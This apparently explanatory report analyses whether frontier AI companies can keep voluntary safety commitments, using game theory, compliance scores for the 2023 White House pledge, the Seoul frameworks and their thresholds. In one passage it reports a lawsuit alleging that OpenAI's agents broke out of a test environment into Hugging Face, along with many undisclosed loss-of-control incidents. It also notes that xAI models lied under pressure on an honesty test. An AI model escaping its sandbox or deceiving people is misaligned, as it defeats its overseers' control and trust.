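# Whether the leading AI companies can agree on shared safety principles

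## The companies, and why a shared principle is hard to keep

A small group of companies builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. The leading American ones, usually called labs, are Anthropic, maker of Claude; OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, maker of Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Different groups of them have also signed joint safety promises, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release or guarding them against theft. The White House announced the first set in July 2023. Others followed in Seoul in May 2024, at the White House in September 2026 and in Paris that November.

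These promises are called voluntary commitments because no law required the companies to make them. Keeping one costs money. A lab that spends an extra two months on testing pays for the delay, while the public gets much of the benefit. The lab may also lose customers to a competitor that skips the extra testing. Each company's willingness to keep its word therefore depends a good deal on what it expects the others to do.

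### Labs and hyperscalers

Few companies own the data centres needed to train and run a frontier model. Those that do and rent out the computing power, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Google is also an AI lab. Amazon and Microsoft finance other labs and host their models, while also building competing models of their own.

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when the shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion, but neither carries a vote. The holders of this non-voting stock are mainly "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale.

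Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Many customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. Google also sells Gemini to many of the same businesses, and Amazon sells its Nova models. In its prospectus, as Lichtenberg quotes it, Anthropic writes that the three cloud companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

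OpenAI is in a similar position, mainly with Microsoft. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, it remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder. It keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, up to a cap, through 2030. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Yet by then Microsoft had begun moving some of its apps' features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own MAI models, according to Stan (2026) in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*.

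Other ties connect rival companies. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in the summer of 2026, which gave it about 5% of the company. Amazon thus owns part of two labs that compete with each other and with Amazon. Google rents computing power to OpenAI under a deal that *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) dates to before April. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX, which owns xAI, about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, though this figure comes from a secondary source, the website The State of AI.

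On balance, these contracts probably push the labs towards speed, though this is not obvious. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and while both contracts run, those minimums average about $28 billion a year. If Anthropic held its next model back for a year, it would still owe that money and would have less revenue to pay it with. The hyperscalers also earn more when the labs train and sell more. But these ties could make restraint easier in some ways. A hyperscaler could in principle be a strong enforcer, since a lab without computing power can neither train a model nor serve its customers. An investor with shares in two rivals also loses less when one overtakes the other.

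### What careful deployment involves

Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether inside the company, with selected partners or with the public. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gave an early account of what responsible deployment would require. Its standard was that most people would find the risks tolerable and the evidence about them acceptable. To meet that standard, a company must test its systems during development, evaluate their likely effects before release, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project that falls short.

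Testing before release currently means checking whether a model can give serious help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards withstand people trying to break them. The results matter only if they can still change the launch date. The next step is staged release, in which the company gives the model to a few users first, watches what they do with it, and widens access if nothing alarming turns up.

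Securing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is a separate job. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. Protecting them means limiting which employees and programs can access them, which slows research.

In incident reporting, a company that discovers a serious misuse or malfunction tells the authorities, or other developers who may have the same weakness. Reporting embarrasses the company and may lead to lawsuits, while the warning mostly benefits other people.

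Holding a model back is the most expensive of these measures, though a company can still put the model to some use. By June 2026 Anthropic had not widely released its Mythos model but was using it with partners to find and fix security flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The company still gives up most of the sales it could have made.

Companies have reasons to do some of this without an agreement. Unsafe products damage reputations and invite lawsuits and regulation. Askell and colleagues doubted that these pressures were strong enough in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth, so the threat of paying damages would do less to deter it. They compared AI with the drug industry, where being early to market is also valuable but companies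 do not usually race to the bottom on safety. They attributed this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure.

### A two-company example

A simple game shows the difficulty. Two companies each choose to be careful or fast, without knowing the other's choice. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one company's payoffs. The numbers are illustrative.

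| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company is fast** | 4 | 1 |

If its rival is careful, a company gets 4 points by going fast and 3 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, the company gets 1 point by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is better by one point either way, so both companies go fast and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Neither company is reckless or mistaken about the risk. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

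A penalty for going fast can help here, while good intentions and better forecasts of the rival's choice do not. If a company that goes fast incurs a penalty F, speed yields 4 − F against a careful rival and 1 − F against a fast one. Care yields more in both cases once F exceeds 1, which was the advantage of speed without the penalty.

That assumes that someone always catches the fast company. If the chance of detection is 40%, the expected penalty is only 0.4 × F, so F must exceed 2.5 for the expected penalty to exceed 1. At a 10% chance, F must exceed 10, well over twice the most that a company can win in this game. When checking is weak, the required penalty soon becomes too large for anyone to realistically collect. At 80% detection, any penalty above 1.25 is enough.

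The game changes if mutual care is worth 5 to each company instead of 3, perhaps because customers pay more for products they trust, or because the industry avoids an accident that would have hurt every company in it. A company with a careful rival now gets 5 from care and 4 from speed, while one with a fast rival still gets 1 from speed and 0 from care. Each company therefore does best by matching the other, and assurance that the rival will be careful is enough to make care the better choice, without any threat of punishment. Game theorists call this version the stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone.

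Askell and colleagues give the general condition for how much assurance a company needs. Let p be the probability that the company assigns to its rival being careful. Care is the better choice when its expected payoff, averaged over the rival's two possible choices, is higher than that of speed. With the new numbers this means 5p > 4p + (1 − p), so p must be above one half. With the original numbers it means 3p > 4p + (1 − p), which no probability satisfies. In the stag hunt, even a small penalty for speed lowers the probability required. An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers it from one half to one quarter.

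They use the same condition to derive five factors that favour cooperation: more trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss for a company that is careful while others race, a smaller gain for a company that races while others are careful, and a worse outcome when everybody races. Safety pledges mainly affect trust, while fines and liability reduce the gain from racing alone.

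Suppose the race in the original table were worse, so that mutual speed gives each company −1 instead of 1. Care is now the best reply to a fast rival, since 0 is better than −1, but speed is still the best reply to a careful one. A company that is sure its competitor will back down therefore has a reason to press on, so two chief executives may sincerely agree that a race would be ruinous and still fail to stop it.

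Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation more likely. A lab that breaks its word this year can expect its rivals to do the same next year. Askell and colleagues thought that one-round games were therefore more likely to make people too pessimistic than too optimistic. They added that very rapid progress would weaken this effect, because a company that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead cares less about later rounds.

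### More rivals, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the original model of an AI race, in which any number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

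When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, each has a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose complete safety, but five still run a 60% risk.

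These percentages are not a forecast, because the model has one finishing line and one winner, whereas AI development may be an endless race in which companies only try to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues pointed this out, and also noted that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' work. Companies have little reason to cut corners to be first when being first is worth little. The direction of the effects does carry over from the older model, in that extra competitors usually make things worse and less hostility always makes them better.

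Surprisingly, the risk in the model rises from one half to two thirds when the two teams in the example know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Openness builds trust in the later paper, but there companies learn whether their rivals are behaving as promised rather than how strong they are. An agreement would ideally reveal whether companies are keeping their promises and hide how capable they are. That is awkward in practice, because competitors can learn something about both from a report that a model has passed or failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

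### Free riders and five questions

A company that stays outside an agreement can gain from the restraint of those inside it. Suppose one of the two companies in the first table accepts a penalty large enough to keep it careful, and the other accepts no penalty. The outsider goes fast and gets 4. The signatory gets 0, but would have got 1 by not signing. The outsider is a free rider, and the prospect of one may stop anybody from signing. This risk also explains why some companies' safety policies contain competitor clauses, which let them loosen a safeguard if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without it.

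Any agreement between AI companies raises five questions, the first of which is who it binds. A pledge that omits one strong lab leaves the others exposed to competition from it. Because the labs depend on large cloud providers for computing power, it also matters whether those providers have signed.

A shared principle is harder to enforce when it is vague. "We will test our models thoroughly" leaves a company free to decide what counts as thorough. Rivals can more easily hold a company to a promise to run named tests and delay the release if the model scores above a stated level. Askell and colleagues observed that a vague agreement may not clearly separate keeping it from breaking it. Other companies then can't tell when to respond, and may retaliate against a lab that thought it was complying.

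In the example, the chance of detecting a breach depends on who checks, because the company itself, an outside auditor and a government inspector will have different access and different reasons to look hard. Outsiders can see some parts of careful deployment, such as the date of a release, but they mostly can't see the quality of the testing or the security of the weights.

A company that breaks a shared principle might face a fine, a lost contract or bad publicity. To deter a breach, the penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by going fast, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Companies have limited power to arrange penalties among themselves, partly because antitrust law forbids competitors to restrict competition by agreement.

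The terms for leaving also matter, because a penalty of 2.5 has no effect on a company that can withdraw the day before it launches. A notice period would give the other signatories time to react and make it safer for them to be careful in the meantime.

In 2018 OpenAI, citing its worry about a race to develop AI, wrote that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level general AI before it did, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". This promise addressed racing directly, but it bound only OpenAI and left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve the help. The sentence provides for no outside check and no penalty for continuing to compete.

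## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

On 21 July 2023 President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House to announce their AI commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the three largest cloud companies, but the commitments did not require a cloud company to check on a lab it supplied.

Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). xAI is not among the sixteen. These commitments are separate from the accord the White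 House announced in September 2026.

The Biden administration presented the pledge as a stopgap. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document containing the full text, calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations would count or who would decide. Michael Depp, a research associate at the think tank CNAS (2023), commented that month that Congress would have to act to move beyond non-binding measures.

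The July text also had a narrow scope. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model that only equalled GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its commitments. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, so the two groups made slightly different promises.

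### What the companies promised

| Commitment | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using staff and outside experts (red-teaming) | Whether the company describes its tests, but not how hard the testers tried |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Whether the company belongs to a forum, but not what it shares there |
| Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Almost nothing |
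| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward scheme exists and what it covers |
| Help users recognise AI-made audio and images | Whether watermarks and detection tools exist and work |
| Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | Whether the reports exist and cover those topics |
| Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias | Whether some research exists |
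| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | Whether some projects exist |

Outsiders can judge the reward schemes, watermarks and public reports fairly well. They mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of testing, information sharing and the security of model weights, although these three commitments do the most to prevent a catastrophe. The testing commitment, for example, covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself.

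Nobody can strictly check whether companies kept the last two commitments. They agreed "generally" to advance safety research, privacy and the protection of children, but set no minimum amount of research, so a company can comply by showing that it did some.

### How Wang and colleagues scored them

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the White House text. The commitment on weights, for instance, became three indicators: secure storage, access only for staff who need it, and a programme to detect insider threats. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, giving 480 scores in total.

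A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers gathered evidence up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. For indicators about a particular model, they judged each company on its flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. Rival companies without a shared rubric would probably disagree more often.

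The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The table shows the scores of the six largest developers beside the average for all 16.

| | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 33 | 100 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 100 | 35 |
| Information sharing | 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 53 |
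| Security of weights | 33 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 23 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 34 |
| Watermarking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Public reporting | 86 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 64 |
| Research on societal risks | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| Society's challenges | 33 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 35 |
| **All 30 indicators** | 67 | 80 | 77 | 67 | 73 | 83 | 53 |

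Companies scored lowest, on average, on securing model weights. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract, which counts Palantir as zero, and 22.9% in the body, which gives Palantir full marks by default because the researchers did not believe that it develops frontier models. Ten other companies scored zero under either method. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Meta's zero is partly a special case because it publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, though the commitment still applied to those weights before release.

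Default points matter more for watermarking, because only eight of the companies made models that produce audio or images, and the others received full marks for having nothing to watermark. Leaving this commitment out lowers the overall average from 53% to about 47%. Every company also gained a point for joining a consortium run by the government's US AI Safety Institute. The marking was strict elsewhere. For example, Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

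The companies did best on commitments that required little sacrifice. All 16 described what their models could do, which also serves to promote them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that dealt with severe risks.

The first seven signatories scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 to compare, so neither gap shows how much the pledge changed companies' behavior, if at all. They suspect that the first seven scored higher because their business practices were a better fit for the commitments.

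### Could the low scorers have complied in private?

A company that guarded its model weights well but disclosed nothing about it scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that only the commitment on public reporting required publication and that companies may have good reasons not to disclose what they do on the others.

This is a fair defence for model weights. A detailed account of the security measures could help someone steal the weights, and the companies had not promised to publish one. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence of how many companies' weights were safe, but it does show that the public had no basis for trusting most of them. Some disclosure was clearly possible, because at least one developer had described each of the three measures. Companies have a similar excuse for information sharing, since they may not be free to reveal what they told a government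 or a competitor.

The defence is weaker for red-teaming, because the companies also agreed under that commitment to "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures". The researchers do not discuss this part. A company that tested a covered model thoroughly but disclosed nothing had kept only part of the commitment.

Secrecy cannot excuse a company's failure to publish reports. It is also a weak excuse for a low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because a scheme that few people know about attracts few reports. Yet eight companies scored zero on those rewards. Some of the original seven could still argue that their models fell outside the scope of the July commitments. Microsoft, for example, was scored on its flagship Phi-4, a small model that may never have met the threshold.

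In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the first seven signatories, giving them a chance to describe measures they had not publicised. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. This makes widespread hidden compliance somewhat less likely, although a company that keeps its security secret would probably keep it from a journalist too.

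The method can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments, because a published policy earns a point whether or not anybody follows it. OpenAI has full marks for red-teaming in the table above, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review written one year after the pledge, cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the *Post* that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

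The two assessments also conflict on OpenAI's reward scheme. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the scheme excluded problems with the models themselves, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points. The assessments agree more on self-replication. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested for it, and Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with covering every risk on the White House list. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

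### After the change of administration

The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive orders on AI safety in early 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). This did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments, which were not rules a president could repeal. But the White House no longer had much interest in checking whether the companies kept them, and the text survives on an archived website marked "frozen in time".

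The Midas Project, a watchdog group cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, said Anthropic deleted the commitments from its transparency page around the start of March 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Wang and colleagues had singled out as a model for others an Anthropic page that matched each promise to the company's actions. In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic links its work on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting to several other pledges, including those made in Seoul, but not to the White House commitments.

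No company seems to have formally withdrawn from the commitments. But the commitments have no notice period or procedure for leaving, so a company could stop keeping them without telling anyone, and outsiders would have trouble determining when it stopped.

### Deception law as an enforcer

The commitments did not provide for an inspector or fines. The best candidate to enforce them was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against companies that deceive the public. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, made this argument within days of the ceremony.

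The law defines deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. To apply this to the pledge, the FTC would have to show that a company made a misleading claim to the public and that the claim mattered to consumers.

The first step looks manageable. Executives affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. Kelley Drye points out that the FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Those programmes were also voluntary. The FTC also considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary person, so careful wording protects a company less.

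It is harder to prove that the claim was misleading. A company that promised to "prioritise" research can cite almost any research as evidence that it did so. Stein-Perlman thought that even a reward scheme excluding many model problems arguably complied. The case would be easier to prove against a company that promised to test for a listed danger and never ran the test.

The last step may be the weakest for the promises that matter most. A subscriber choosing a chatbot probably gives little thought to who can copy its weights, and the victims of a theft might never have been customers. The International Center for Law & Economics stresses the need for a material representation in its objections to a newer FTC proposal on AI. It thinks the agency may lack a viable basis to enforce the proposal.

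The FTC at first seemed willing to act. Its consumer protection chief, Samuel Levine, said in June 2024 that the agency was not "hoping self-regulation is going to protect the public" (Axios, *FTC consumer chief fires warning on false AI claims*, 2024). By the summer of 2026, its main concern had become companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed aims (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC does not appear to have brought any case over the 2023 pledge.

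States have nearly identical powers, and California has used them against OpenAI. In November 2026 it sued over an attack that July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. The case concerns those assurances rather than the White House pledge, but the legal idea is much the same. No court has ruled on the allegations.

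The lawsuit shows that investigators can learn more than readers of company documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General still accuses the company of withholding details.

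Deception law punishes a company for breaking its word, so a careless company that promised nothing is safer from a deception claim than a fairly careful one that promised too much. This gives lawyers a reason to advise vague pledges, or none. California has partly avoided the problem by also suing OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that the public shares.

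The penalties could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of its unfair competition law, Xinhua reports, so a thousand violations by each would cost $5 million. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the violations, and either order could cost it much more.

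## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks that followed

Ten months after the White House ceremony, 16 companies signed a more demanding pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced it on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul. Nine had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

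Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and to explain how it would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model reached one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. Each was to publish its thresholds and plans in a document called a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

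This goes well beyond the White House text, under which a company could test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway. The Seoul signatories also affirmed the eight White House promises, in slightly looser words, as current best practice. xAI, Mistral and Zhipu therefore took on promises they had not made at the White House.

Each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". The signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they appointed nobody to check and set no penalty. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

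The Seoul commitments make no exception for a company whose rival is less careful. But the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they announced the change and gave their reasons. Two years later, it became important whether this right covered dropping the promise to stop.

### Who met the deadline

Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks from 2023 when they signed. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, nine of the original 16 companies had published a finished framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published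 nothing.

Three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four signatories: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). Of the four, only Nvidia and Magic published frameworks. The list had barely changed by December 2025, when 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework and six still had none.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic deleting the White House commitments, applied a stricter test. It found that ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole pledge, including Meta, which had published a framework. Anthropic received the best grade, a B−, and six companies received an F, according to the group's press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). The group considered every company's risk thresholds vague,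 including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

xAI was late twice. It had given itself until 10 May 2025 to finish its draft and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. Its framework of 30 December 2025 begins with a statement that it complies with a new California law on frontier AI (xAI (2025)). The law may have been the stronger prompt, though xAI had already finished an earlier version by then.

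The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company without a frontier model may have no model to withhold. That is a partial excuse, but the company still promised to publish a framework, and the promise has no exception for companies that have fallen behind.

### The Chinese companies' pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, through an industry alliance. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, none of which had signed the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw a strong similarity to the international pledges and called the agreement between Chinese and American developers surprising.

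AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarizes the Chinese companies' pledge to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support safety research. The summary lists no threshold of intolerable risk and no promise to withhold a model, which suggests that the pledge is closer to the White House commitments than to the Seoul ones. The pledge still matters to an American lab deciding how much restraint it can exercise without falling behind, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the competitors most often said to be ignoring safety.

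### How a safety framework works

A framework links a danger to a decision in four steps. A good example is Anthropic's rule on known chemical and biological weapons, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That version has been in effect since 8 July and was still the latest that METR listed in November.

The first step is a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do. Here, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them.

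Next, the company tests the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices and checked how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are additional AI programs that screen for dangerous material. It exempts some trusted users from them, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights from theft.

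Finally, somebody decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make this decision. They send it with the risk report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a model can largely automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but this does not assess whether its judgements were right.

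OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had shown a large advance in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI has since released the model to the public, which its framework allows if the company judges the safeguards sufficient. When a model crosses a threshold, the company usually has to do more work before release, and it stops only if that work fails.

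In April 2026, Google DeepMind added warning levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, below its critical ones. A model that reaches one gets an assessment and proportionate safeguards, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes. The company also raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-funded criminals.

### What the frameworks share and where their thresholds differ

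METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks as they stood that December. All 12 include safeguards on release, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine have capability thresholds, although setting thresholds was a central promise in Seoul. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia's frameworks have none.

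The frameworks cover the promise to stop less fully. Nine have conditions for halting a release and eight have conditions for halting development, but only six have both: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has neither. Half of the companies that published a framework had therefore not put their full promise in writing. METR counted Anthropic among the six based on a version of its framework that the company replaced two months later.

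Only seven frameworks contain a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This matters because a weak test can leave a model's measured abilities below any threshold.

Most of the companies watch for the same dangers, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but their thresholds vary much more. The table lists the thresholds for biological weapons, using METR's quotations for every company except Anthropic, whose wording is from July 2026.

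| | What would count as crossing the line | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI (High) | Meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help to groups with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Help that lets a non-expert reliably make and use a weapon | Other public research and tools |
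| Meta | "Uniquely" enabling a catastrophic scenario | Whatever else could enable it |
| xAI | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | Not applicable |

As the last column shows, OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so its threshold stays the same whatever other companies release. Amazon compares its models with what is already available to the public. If that includes rivals' chatbots, as the wording seems to allow, each dangerous release by a competitor makes Amazon's next model look less dangerous. Amazon could then loosen its standard without rewriting it or announcing a change.

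xAI measures something else entirely. Its test shows whether the model refuses restricted questions, and not whether it could help if it did answer. That is useful for judging a public chatbot but not for judging the danger of a theft, since a thief can train the refusals away. xAI's threshold for honesty was lenient as well: its models could lie in just under half of the cases on a test that puts them under pressure to do so.

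The thresholds for automated AI research show how hard it is to define a threshold precisely. OpenAI's Critical level includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross this threshold if AI tools greatly sped up the research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, but it admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold does not bind a company very tightly if the company can rewrite it as its models approach it.

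### Competitor clauses

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic each make their restraint depend on their rivals in a different way.

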